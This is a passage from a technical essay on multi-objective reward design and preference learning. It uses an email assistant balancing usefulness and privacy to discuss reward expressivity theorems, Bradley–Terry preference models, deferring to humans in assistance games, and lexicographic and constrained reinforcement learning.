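In all of these exceptions, the rule no longer has a conflict to resolve, because at most one objective affects the ranking.

No weight on privacy, however large, can reproduce the lexicographic rule if the assistant can mix policies in any proportion. A weight of 1,000 on privacy and 1 on usefulness puts the five policies in the right order, but it gets the order wrong for some mixtures. If the assistant follows A with a probability of 70.01% and C otherwise, its expected scores are 7.001 for usefulness and 2.999 for privacy. The lexicographic rule ranks this mixture below D, which has a privacy score of 3, but the weighted sum ranks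 it above D, by about 3,006 to 3,003. A larger weight would correct this pair but get the order wrong for another mixture whose privacy score was even closer to 3.

A single reward can't express threshold-counting either, but for a different reason. A policy that follows B 99% of the time and D otherwise scores 3.99 on both objectives. It reaches neither threshold, so it ties with D under threshold-counting. But any single reward that ranks B above D must also rank this mixture above D.

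The theorem only rules out reproducing a multi-objective rule exactly with a single reward. A designer who used the weight of 1,000 would get most comparisons right. Skalse and Abate leave open how much people could lose by approximating the rule with a single reward, and the loss might be small for some applications.

### Which axioms the rules violate

The lexicographic rule violates continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) imagine an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Continuity would require the risk to become acceptable at some low enough probability. They prove that when preferences are otherwise well behaved, representing them takes two numbers, the probability of avoiding the disaster and the expected utility if it does not happen. The second number counts only when the first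 is tied. This extends Hausner's 1954 theorem that dropping continuity alone leads to lists of numbers in order of priority.

Someone with such preferences still ranks every pair of options, so lexicographic priority differs from incommensurability. It is also very strict. If the disaster is a leak of the woman's medical records, her assistant would have to refuse any gain in usefulness, however large, that raised the chance of a leak by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that, in practice, people may rarely have objectives they would never trade off. They also note that a designer who knows the environment and knows it will not change may find a single reward that is good enough for the task.

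The constrained rule violates independence. Policy C has enough privacy and A does not, so the rule ranks C above A. Independence then requires C to rank above a coin toss between A and C. But the toss has an expected privacy score of 5, which is enough, and it is more useful than C, so the rule ranks the toss above C. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that, in practice, one policy without randomness is always best under a lexicographic rule, wherever the system starts, whereas under a constraint the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting point.

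### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate's theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about groups of people. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members have utility functions, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member's expected utility is the same in both. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

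In Skalse and Abate's version, objectives take the place of people, and the outcomes are complete runs of the system. The result does not follow directly from Harsanyi's, because he assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every possible gamble over them. A reinforcement learning system may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles over them.

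A familiar objection to combining people's interests by a weighted sum does not carry over well to the assistant. A parent with one sweet and two children might prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child, because the toss gives both a chance. No weighted sum can rank the toss above both of the other options. This is a good reason to doubt that a group's preferences should satisfy independence. But usefulness and privacy are not people, so the woman does not owe either of them a fair chance.

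### Averages and single runs

The worst-case rule ranks T, a coin toss between policies A and C, above both A and C. T has a worst score of 5, while A and C each have a worst score of 0. No single reward can produce this ranking, because T's expected total is the average of the totals for A and C, and an average cannot be higher than both. This argument is much simpler than the theorem, and it applies to every kind of reward, including rewards that depend on the entire history.

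T also beats B on average, by 5 to 4 on each objective. If the woman cares only about averages and randomising is possible, as it is for language models, then B is no longer Pareto-optimal and she loses nothing if a weighted sum never selects it. Once every mixture is available, each Pareto-optimal pair of averages maximises some weighted sum. Ties remain a difficulty, because with equal weights A, C and T all score 5 and training could end at any of the three.

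However, no run of T gives her 5 for both usefulness and privacy. In half of the runs, the assistant permanently draws on her medical and bank records without restriction, and in the other half it writes only generic replies. She could instead take the lower score from each run and then average those scores. Under this version of the worst-case rule, T scores 0 because every run includes a 0, while B scores 4 and comes first.

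A single reward can express this version by giving each run the lower of its two scores. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers only rules that depend on the expected total for each objective. Two policies can have the same expected totals and still differ run by run. A policy that reliably scored 5 on both objectives would have the same averages as T, but the woman would have good reason to prefer it to T.

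Whether she should judge averages or single runs depends on whether good results can make up for bad ones. A few dull letters matter little if hundreds of others are useful, so an average over letters is a reasonable measure of usefulness. But she cannot take back a medical detail once a stranger has read it, even if the assistant would have kept it private in another run, so for privacy, at least, she has reason to look at single runs. If a company installed T for a million customers, it could report the same averages even though about half of those customers would have no privacy.

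Skalse and Abate study a similar choice for a single objective. Someone might prefer a policy that reliably earns a total reward of 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the second has a higher average, 5.5. Most people would likewise prefer $900,000 for certain to an even chance of $2,000,000. Economists often model this caution by transforming each total with a function that rises less and less steeply, then averaging the results.

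Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards generally cannot express a different attitude to risk while keeping the same ranking of runs. Their Theorem 2 assumes that each step's reward counts for at least half as much as the previous one's. If two rewards then put all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and this difference does not affect attitudes to risk. An exception is an environment where each situation can be reached in only one way, so that the situation itself is a record of the past.

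This counts against Silver and colleagues' statement that a single reward can represent caution about risk, unless they allow the reward to depend on the past. Abel and colleagues say that the independence axiom rules out such caution, and cite the Allais paradox, in which people's preference between two gambles reverses when a part common to both changes. Skalse and Abate describe a different kind of caution, which satisfies independence and conflicts only with the axiom about time.

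### Picking one policy or ranking them all

A designer who only wants the assistant to follow B, and doesn't care how the reward ranks the alternatives, can give 0 to every action B would take and −1 to every other action. This makes B the best policy. Skalse and Abate show that this method works for any policy that is stationary and deterministic, which means it chooses actions based only on the present situation and without randomness.

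They ask for the whole ranking because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment. It then matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that training does find. The designer's reward deducts one point for copying out a whole calendar entry and the same for quoting a bank statement. If training did not find B, the reward would not steer it towards D, which is nearly as good, and away from A. The designer also had to know that B was the right policy before she could write the reward, so this method cannot be used to learn what the woman wants.

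Still, ranking every policy correctly is a demanding standard, since a reward fails it by misordering even two terrible policies that training would never produce. A weaker standard divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and requires only that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one. But Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount an earlier proof that no Markov reward can meet even this standard for some divisions. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always go in the same direction. If a Markov reward makes always going left and always going right both optimal, then it also makes any mixture of left and right turns optimal, although mixtures violate the instruction.

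They also show that no Markov reward can make a randomised policy the only best one, although someone might want that for a game of rock, paper, scissors. A reward can tie T with A and C, but it cannot make T the only best policy.

### Rewards that depend on history

The axiom about time is necessary only because Markov rewards ignore the past. Bowling and colleagues note that if a reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. The reward for each step is then simply the change in utility that the step brings about:

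r(t, given h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

However, the system, or whoever supplies the reward, may need to remember the entire history. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar problem for policies that depend on history, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a run. With two possible actions at each step, there are more than a billion possible sequences of thirty actions.

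Many objectives require only a little memory. A reward machine has a few internal states, moves between them as events happen, and gives a reward that depends on its current state. For example, a machine with two states could record whether the assistant has disclosed something private, giving it a point for each useful reply before a disclosure and nothing afterward. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) describes such machines as a compact way to represent some rewards that depend on the entire history. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), researchers have recently turned to them because Markov rewards often cannot express complex objectives.

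Memory is also necessary when objectives lose importance at different speeds. Vamplew and colleagues had argued that a single reward could not combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait. Their claim was too strong as stated, since a reward can depend on how hungry an animal is. Pitis, Bailey and Ba later gave a more exact version, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) expanded it into a full paper.

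Suppose that each day an assistant can earn either 2 points for usefulness or 1 point for privacy. From today's standpoint, points for usefulness lose half their value with each day of delay, and points for privacy lose a tenth. Today the choice is between 2 and 1, tomorrow between 1 and 0.9, and the day after between 0.5 and 0.81. The best plan is to choose usefulness for two days and privacy from then on. A Markov reward cannot single out this plan, because the assistant's situation is the same every day except for the date.

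Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of specifying goals and rate eight as more expressive than Markov rewards, including lexicographic priorities and constraints. They explain that Markov rewards remain popular because standard algorithms can work with them efficiently. They also point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues, who expand the situation to include a running total, which helps with goals such as keeping a total within a range. Running totals for usefulness and privacy would similarly make it possible to base each run's reward on the lower of the two.

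The restriction to Markov rewards may matter less for language models than these proofs suggest. In RLHF, the reward model takes the whole request and answer as input, so its score can depend on anything in them. The restriction is more serious for an agent that receives a separate reward for each step of a long task.

Other objectives depend on what a system could do, so a record of what it has done is not enough to judge whether they are met. For example, the woman might want to always be able to recall a letter, even if she never does. Skalse and Abate prove that in any given environment some ordinary reward can express such an objective, but that no single reward can express it in every environment, because what is possible differs between environments. A designer would have to work out in advance which situations still allow a recall, and do it again whenever the mail system changed.

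Adding memory also does not let a reward express preferences that violate completeness or independence. Even with a perfect record of the past, the reward would give A and C one number each, so it could not leave them unranked, and it would give T the average of the two.

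## What can be learned from people's comparisons

Even when some reward function could express what a person wants, a system still has to learn that function. Usually its only evidence is which of two answers people picked, and very different preferences can lead to the same choices.

### From picks to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which connects people's picks to scores, is simplest in terms of odds. If p is the probability that a person picks answer 1 over answer 2, then

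log(p / (1 − p)) = r₁ − r₂

It follows that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people pick answer 1 over answer 2 by two to one, and answer 2 over answer 3 by the same odds, they should pick answer 1 over answer 3 by four to one, or 80% of the time. Developers rely on this kind of inference because they cannot ask people about every pair. But the inference can fail even when people's choices give a consistent ranking. If people picked answer 1 over answer 3 only 70% of the time, the majority choices would still rank the three answers in the same order, but no set of scores would fit all three figures.

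Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a model of an unreliable judge. Each answer has a fixed utility for her, but she adds a random error to each utility before picking the answer with the larger total. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, her choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

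To fit a reward model, developers measure its error on each recorded choice as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that choice. Suppose the model scores answer 1 one point above answer 2, which means it assigns a 73% probability to a person picking answer 1. Its error is 0.31 if the person picked answer 1 and 1.31 if she picked answer 2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average error. If 73% of people pick answer 1, the average error is lowest when the model scores answer 1 about one point above answer 2.

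### What one pick leaves out

As Wang's holiday example showed, the same recorded pick can come from a settled preference, an arbitrary choice or a preference that the person formed while choosing. In each case, training raises the score of the chosen answer by the same amount.

Asking the person again helps to some extent. If her pick was arbitrary, she will probably change it about half the time, whereas someone with a settled preference will mostly repeat it. But she would also repeat her pick if she formed a preference during the first comparison, so repetition doesn't show that she had the preference beforehand. Asking many people doesn't solve this either, since an even split has several possible explanations.

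### Preferences that go round in a circle

Some sets of comparisons fit no scores at all. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers to one prompt. People pick answer 1 over answer 2 with probability 2/3, answer 2 over answer 3 with probability 2/3, and answer 3 over answer 1 with probability 2/3. Each of these is odds of two to one, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to

log 2 + log 2 + log 2 = 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08

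With any scores, however, the differences around the cycle add up to

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

Each of the three answers wins one comparison and loses another at the same odds, so the best fit gives them all the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Three answers that people found equally good would also get equal scores, so the reward model's scores don't show whether people's preferences formed a cycle or were evenly split.

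A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, which has been known since the eighteenth century. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the number of people grows. This result must depend on how much opinions vary, since people who all agreed would never produce a cycle.

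One person's preferences can also be circular. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose the woman rates three letters from 1 to 3 for usefulness, privacy and warmth, and prefers whichever of two letters rates higher on at least two attributes. If the ratings are 3, 2, 1 for the first letter, 2, 1, 3 for the second and 1, 3, 2 for the third, she prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Her preferences violate transitivity, but this is not incommensurability, because she has a definite preference between any two letters.

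### Two sources of error

Reward models usually turn each answer into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then calculate a score from the list. Two answers with the same representation must get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that this splits a reward model's avoidable error into two terms:

avoidable error = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, q)

Here p is the true share of people who pick one answer over the other, q is the reward model's prediction of that share, and p̃ is the average of p across all pairs of answers that have the same representation as this pair. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities, which is zero only when they are equal.

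The representation term, on the left, is the error from treating different answers as the same. The aggregation term, on the right, is the error from forcing the remaining comparisons onto one scale. In the cycle, suppose the representation records only one feature, which answers 1 and 3 share. They must then get the same score, so the model predicts that answer 1 beats answer 3 half the time, when it actually wins only a third of the time. Adding another feature can separate all three answers, but the model must then fit the full cycle, which no scores can do.

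In this example, the total is about 0.057 per comparison of two different answers under both representations. The richer one only moves the error from the representation term to the aggregation term. Dong and colleagues go further and claim that a representation can be too rich. They prove a lower bound for each term and show that one bound falls and the other rises as the representation gains detail. This does not show that the total is lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a richer representation keeps every distinction of the old one, the model can give the same scores as before without using the new detail. The lowest achievable error on the same comparisons therefore cannot rise unless developers restrict which scores the model may give.

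Dong and colleagues tested the split on one synthetic dataset and three real ones:

- The synthetic data came from several types of simulated people, who shared part of a ranking but also had preferences that formed cycles across types.
- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers turned into comparisons.
- Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi.
- MT-Bench contains human judgements of answers in conversations of several turns.

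They represented the jokes, sushi and answers with two existing language encoders, varied the amount of detail, and fitted one score to each group of items with the same representation. In their published graphs, the representation term falls and the aggregation term rises as detail increases, and their total is often lowest at an intermediate level. Since extra detail alone cannot make the best fit worse, the total's rise beyond that level probably reflects how they fitted or evaluated the scores. In the DPO tests, for instance, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group.

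These tests are better evidence about disagreement between people than about conflicting preferences within one person. One person's joke ratings or sushi rankings cannot contain a cycle, so any cycles in those two datasets must come from combining different people's answers.

Another synthetic test ran for ten rounds. In each round, the researchers fitted a reward, then shifted the data towards answers that scored well, much as RLHF makes such answers more common. The total error rose over the rounds. The researchers also proved that this process can settle only once every answer in the data has the same score, because any difference in scores would shift the data again.

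### Hidden context and the Borda count

Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing or what the answer is for. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that a reward fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival each voter ranks below them. For comparison data, this means ranking answers by their average share of wins against the others.

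When people compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average share of wins. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average share equals its actual average share, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the error. A higher score means a higher predicted share against every other answer, so an answer with a higher score must also have a higher actual average share.

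Suppose 100 customers compare three replies. Reply X names the medical appointment, reply Y gives a vague excuse, and reply Z does not answer the question. Sixty customers rank them X, Y, Z, and the other forty rank them Y, Z, X.

| Reply | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

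The fitted reward ranks Y first, although most customers prefer X to Y. If the developers removed Z from the data, X would come first. So the order of two replies can depend on which other replies are in the comparison set. Developers could miss this problem because the majority preferences here don't form a cycle.

The Borda count can also differ from average utility because it doesn't measure how much people care. If each of the sixty gains 10 points from having X instead of Y, and each of the forty loses 1, X is better by 5.6 points on average, but Y gets the highest reward. Now suppose Z is removed, the sixty gain only 1 point each, and the forty lose 10 each because X exposes their medical history. Y is then better by 3.4 points on average, but X gets the higher reward.

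A single person's choices can depend on context missing from the data. For example, a woman may want medical details in letters to her doctor but never in letters to clients. If the data don't show who each letter is for, her choices may split evenly, and the reward model will give letters with and without those details the same score. Her preferences don't conflict, and recording the recipient would solve the problem.

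Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal what types of people a population contains, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. When the data is anonymous, this is because different populations can produce the same comparisons. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Rankings would separate the two populations, because answer 2 would always be in the middle in the divided population but only a third of the time in the random one. Recording which person made which picks should also help, since several picks by the same person amount to a partial ranking.

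### When forced choices look like mistakes

If a person cannot rank two answers but must pick one, a system may infer that she makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies how this affects whether the system lets her decide. The paper uses the assistance game introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a system tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from her choices. The system can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer, which means letting her approve the proposal or switch the system off.

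Suppose an assistant is certain that sending a letter is worth 5 points to a woman and not sending it is worth 4. If she makes the right decision only 80% of the time, deferring to her is worth 4.8 points on average, so the assistant does better by just sending the letter. Now suppose sending the letter is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0, while not sending it is still worth 4. Both options are then worth 4 on average, but deferring to her is worth 5.2, because she knows something about the letter's value that the assistant doesn't, even though she is still right only 80% of the time.

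Benavoli and colleagues prove general versions of both points. They also consider a person who has several utilities, such as one for usefulness and one for privacy, and who may say she cannot compare two options.

| The person | The system's knowledge of her utility | Deferring when she has one utility | Deferring when she has several and may say "cannot compare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | Certain | As good as the best alternative | Never dominated |
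| Makes no mistakes | Uncertain | Always optimal | Never dominated |
| Makes mistakes | Certain | Never optimal | Always dominated |
| Makes mistakes | Uncertain | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

Forced choices can make a person who makes no mistakes look like one who does. In one model, a person makes a forced choice by weighing her utilities, but the weights vary a little each time. Suppose her weight on usefulness averages 0.55 and typically varies by about 0.05. She picks policy A over C whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 84% of the time, and picks C the other 16%. She never picks D over B, because B is better on both objectives.

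A system that assumes she has one utility would treat the 16% as mistakes. If it were also certain about that utility, it would never defer to her. Its certainty would be unjustified, and her supposed mistakes would show only that the question had no settled answer.

In Benavoli and colleagues' formula, her apparent error grows with the difference between two options' usefulness gap and their privacy gap. A leads C by 10 on usefulness and trails by 10 on privacy, so the difference is 20. B leads D by 1 on both, so the difference is 0. A system could detect that she reverses herself only when objectives conflict. The standard Bradley–Terry model does not capture this pattern because it assumes the same random error for every pair.

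Forced choices can also distort the scores. Suppose the woman picks a slightly improved version of A over the original 95% of the time, but splits evenly whenever she has to choose between C and either version. This is what the small-improvement test would look like in forced-choice data. The best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for the improved A, 0 for C and −0.66 for the original. The reward model would therefore predict that she picks the improved A over C, and C over the original A, 66% of the time each, which gives a definite order to two pairs that she cannot rank.

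Benavoli and colleagues' theorem is too narrow to support their conclusion that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start because they force choices. It applies to a system that calculates the value of deferring from a learned utility, and standard RLHF doesn't train language models to make that calculation. The result that the system never defers also requires it to be certain about the person's utility. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy comparisons generated from one utility, a system that used only its best estimate never deferred, while systems that kept track of their uncertainty deferred in some of the games.

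Deferring must also place little burden on the person. If each message burdens her even slightly, a system that is certain about her utility never defers, even if she makes no mistakes.

### Allowing "cannot compare"

The obvious remedy is to let people decline to choose. According to Benavoli and colleagues, deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is then never dominated. This is weaker than being optimal, because carrying out the proposal may also be undominated, so the system may defer to her but does not have to. The remedy does not help if the person makes mistakes and the system is certain about what she wants.

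People reveal more about their preferences when they can keep both options than when they must pick one. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utilities who rejects an option only if another beats it on both. If option A scores 9.1 and 8.88 on the two utilities and option B scores 9.47 and 3.05, she keeps both because each is better on one utility. If she compares B with option C, which scores 7.25 and 1.79, she rejects C because it is worse on both. From 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered the shape of both utilities.

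It recovered the order of the options on each utility. Doubling every privacy score would not change any of her choices, so they cannot show how much usefulness she would give up for a point of privacy. An assistant that learned from them could identify A, B and C as Pareto-optimal and discard D. But it would still count the choice between A and C as hard even if A's usefulness rose to 100, as one would expect from Wang's objection to Pareto methods.

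A "both" answer is also ambiguous, because the woman might have one utility and be unable to notice differences smaller than some threshold. Benavoli and colleagues model this case separately, and her answers can still pass the small-improvement test. Suppose the threshold is 1 point, the original A is worth 5, C is worth 5.5 and the improved A is worth 6.2. She notices the 1.2-point difference between the two versions of A, but cannot choose between C and either version.

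Improving A a second time would distinguish between the two explanations. If she has one utility and notices only differences of more than 1 point, two noticeable improvements make the final version of A more than 2 points better than the original. C is at most 1 point better than the original, so she must pick the final version over C. If she still cannot choose, a single utility with a threshold does not explain her answers. A developer could run this test with three or four questions, although careless answers would make it less reliable.

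### Preferences without scores

Another approach predicts the winner of each pair separately instead of assigning scores, so it allows for cyclic preferences. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, a method by Munos and colleagues that treats alignment as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal of training is to find a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

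In the cycle, always giving answer 1 fails this standard, because a policy that always gives answer 3 beats it two times out of three. The solution is to give each answer a third of the time, which breaks even against any other policy. In the example with 100 customers, the solution is to always give reply X, because X beats each of the others. Unlike the Borda count, this result doesn't depend on whether Z is in the data.

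The method can recover which option wins each comparison and by how much. It cannot show why a cycle exists, whether it comes from one person or a group, or how strongly anyone cares. The forty customers whose medical history X exposes are still worse off. Choosing at random among three kinds of reply is also a strange way to respect the woman's own wishes if some replies reveal things she cannot take back.

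### Recovering several rewards

Comparisons would be more useful if a system could work out from them a separate reward for each objective and the weight a person puts on each. Researchers call this multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a weighted sum of several rewards as each option's score.

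If the rewards are known, finding the weights is straightforward. Suppose one reply is a point more useful than another and a point less private. If the woman picks it 55% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.2, so her weight on usefulness must be about 0.2 higher than her weight on privacy. If the weights add up to 1, they are about 0.6 and 0.4. Cherukuri and Lala prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and that halving the error in the weights takes about four times as many comparisons. The compared options must also differ in enough ways. If every pair of replies traded one point of privacy for one point of usefulness, her choices would reveal only the difference between her weights.

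Cherukuri and Lala say they aim to recover the rewards too, but their proof sketch assumes the reward differences are already known. Overall comparisons could not supply those differences, because people's picks depend only on the weighted sum, not on how it divides into objectives. For example, a reply could score 5 from 10 points of usefulness at a weight of 0.5 or from 20 points at a weight of 0.25, and people's picks would be the same.

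Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by asking more questions. People say which of two courses of action better serves each value, and which they prefer overall. They can also say they are indifferent. For each value, the method fits one reward using everyone's answers about that value. It then sorts people into groups, finds the weights on these rewards that best reproduce each group's overall preferences, and moves people to whichever group fits them best. As it trains policies for the groups, it asks people to compare the policies' behaviour and uses their answers to update the rewards and weights.

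The tests used simulated people in two small worlds. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives above all else. The 15 people in this test had five sets of weights among them. In the other world, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, and the 28 people had 14 sets of weights among them. The table shows the share of new comparisons that this method and an earlier multi-objective method got right, averaged over ten runs.

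| World | Type of comparison | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Overall preference | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Firefighters | Professionalism | 96.7% | 86.3% |
| Firefighters | Proximity | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Car | Overall preference | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Car | Achievement | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Car | Safety | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Car | Comfort | 74.8% | 64.9% |

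In the car world, the earlier method predicted overall preferences almost as well but was much worse on safety and comfort. A system can therefore predict people's choices while being wrong about the objectives behind them, which would matter as soon as someone's weights changed. In the firefighter world, the new method usually found four groups although there were five sets of weights, partly because it was designed to favor fewer groups.

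The method depends on people largely agreeing about what each value means, even if they weigh the values differently. If half of them thought privacy meant hiding medical facts and the other half thought it meant hiding their address, one shared privacy reward would fit neither half well. The method also needs many comparisons, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it would have to work with fewer in real applications.

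The method cannot represent incommensurable options, because it gives each group one set of weights and therefore a complete ranking. It also cannot represent someone who prefers the compromise policy B to both A and C. The tests could not reveal either weakness, since every simulated person chose by a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave modelling people who combine their values in other ways to future work.

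## Models and simulations of priorities, prohibitions and learned trade-offs

A woman who prefers the compromise policy B needs an assistant that does not decide by a weighted sum. Its developers could put privacy strictly ahead of usefulness, set a minimum level of privacy, or let the assistant learn from experience when people reward each objective. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward generally cannot reproduce a strict priority or a minimum level. Algorithms that keep the objectives separate can still learn such rules, and researchers have tested several of them in simulations.

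### Privacy first

If privacy has lexicographic priority, the assistant follows policy C, which scores 0 for usefulness and 10 for privacy. It would stay with C even if the developers found a policy that scored 10 for usefulness and 9.9 for privacy. Few people value privacy enough to turn that policy down.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, soften the rule with a tolerance, τ. For each objective, their agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each possible action. It then chooses an action in four steps:

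1. Start with all the available actions.
2. Find the highest estimate for privacy, and discard every action whose estimate is more than τ below it.
3. Do the same for usefulness among the actions that are left, and then for any further objectives in order.
4. Pick at random from the actions that remain.

Now and then the agent takes a random action instead, so that it keeps learning about actions it would otherwise ignore. After each action it updates its estimate for every objective i:

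new Qᵢ = (1 − α) · old Qᵢ + α · (Rᵢ + γ · best next Qᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the reward the agent has just received, α sets how fast it learns, and γ discounts later rewards. The "best next Qᵢ" is the highest estimate in the new situation among the actions that survived the comparison on higher-priority objectives. The agent therefore never expects usefulness that it could get only by sacrificing privacy.

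The tolerance is necessary because estimates contain errors. While the agent is learning, two equally private actions will rarely have exactly equal estimates, so without a tolerance usefulness would almost never count. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns the correct lexicographic policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, it keeps trying all of them, and τ is smaller than the smallest true difference between two actions. Developers usually can't know that difference in advance. Small concessions at each step can add up, so for any τ the proof guarantees only that the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ / (1 − γ). With τ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 10 points, which is C's entire lead over A in privacy.

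If the developers apply a tolerance of 0.1 to whole policies, the assistant accepts the policy that scores 10 for usefulness and 9.9 for privacy. But its choice can then depend on options it doesn't take. Suppose it can choose between C, a policy P that scores 2 and 9.9, and a policy Q that scores 6 and 9.8. Q is more than 0.1 below C on privacy, so the assistant picks P. If C becomes unavailable, Q is within 0.1 of the best remaining privacy score, and the assistant switches to Q because it is more useful.

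### A floor on privacy

Requiring privacy to be at least 4 in every run selects policy B. Policies A and D fall below this floor, and B is more useful than C. Unlike lexicographic priority, this rule allows privacy to be traded for usefulness, but only down to the floor.

Learning algorithms often enforce a floor with a penalty that adjusts itself. The agent maximises

usefulness + λ · (privacy − floor)

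and after each round of training the algorithm changes λ, the weight on privacy:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η · (floor − privacy)

where η sets the size of the change. If privacy is below the floor, λ rises and privacy counts for more in the next round. If privacy is above the floor, λ falls. Skalse and colleagues use the same device in a second family of lexicographic algorithms, except that their floor is the level of privacy that training has already reached, minus a small tolerance. Their floor therefore rises as the agent finds more private policies.

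With a floor of 4 on average privacy, this method does not find B, because each round of training still maximises a weighted sum. A scores highest when λ is below 1 and C when λ is above 1, so the weight hovers around 1 while the assistant alternates between A and C. Following A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time gives average scores of 6 for usefulness and 4 for privacy. This meets the floor and is more useful than B on average, but the woman has no privacy in 60% of runs.

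To get B, the developers have to penalise individual runs. Suppose they subtract a penalty λ for every run that scores below 4 on privacy. A then scores 10 − λ, B scores 4 and C scores 0. λ keeps rising for as long as the assistant uses A. Once λ passes 6, B is the best policy, and λ stops rising because there are no more violations.

The privacy floor also has faults. It rules out a policy that scores 10 for usefulness and 3.9 for privacy, and leaves B. Privacy above 4 doesn't count, so a policy scoring 4.1 for usefulness and 4 for privacy ranks above one scoring 4 and 9. Raising the floor from 4 to 4.1 rules out B and leaves C, which is of no use to the woman. Someone has to choose the floor, and by doing so they settle most of the trade-off.

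Lexicographic priority doesn't require developers to set a minimum level of safety. Skalse and colleagues recommend it where developers want an agent to be as safe as possible but don't know how much safety is achievable. Without knowing this, developers could choose a minimum that is impossible to meet or one that lets the agent be less safe than it could be.

### Three simulated tasks

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with existing methods on three tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. Each task has a reward for performance and a cost for unsafe behaviour. In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. In GridNav, it crosses a large grid to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. In Intersection, it drives a car through dense traffic,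 earning 10 points for arriving and incurring a cost of 1 for each collision.

The table compares the lexicographic algorithms with RCPO, a method by Tessler and colleagues that limits the average cost. LDQN chooses actions using the four steps above, while LA2C and LPPO use the adjustable penalty.

| Task | LDQN | LA2C and LPPO | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Quite safe, with the most reward of the safer methods | Quite safe, with the least reward of the safer methods | Quite safe, with reward in between |
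| GridNav | Safest, but no reward | Less safe, with the most reward | About as safe as LA2C and LPPO, with low reward |
| Intersection | About as many collisions as random driving, but rising reward | The same, with LA2C among the best on reward | The same, and among the best on reward |

They also tested an algorithm by Chow and colleagues that limits how often a run's cost exceeds a bound, which is closer to requiring every run to meet a minimum standard. It had difficulty staying safe in CartSafe, but in GridNav it was about as safe as RCPO and received much higher reward.

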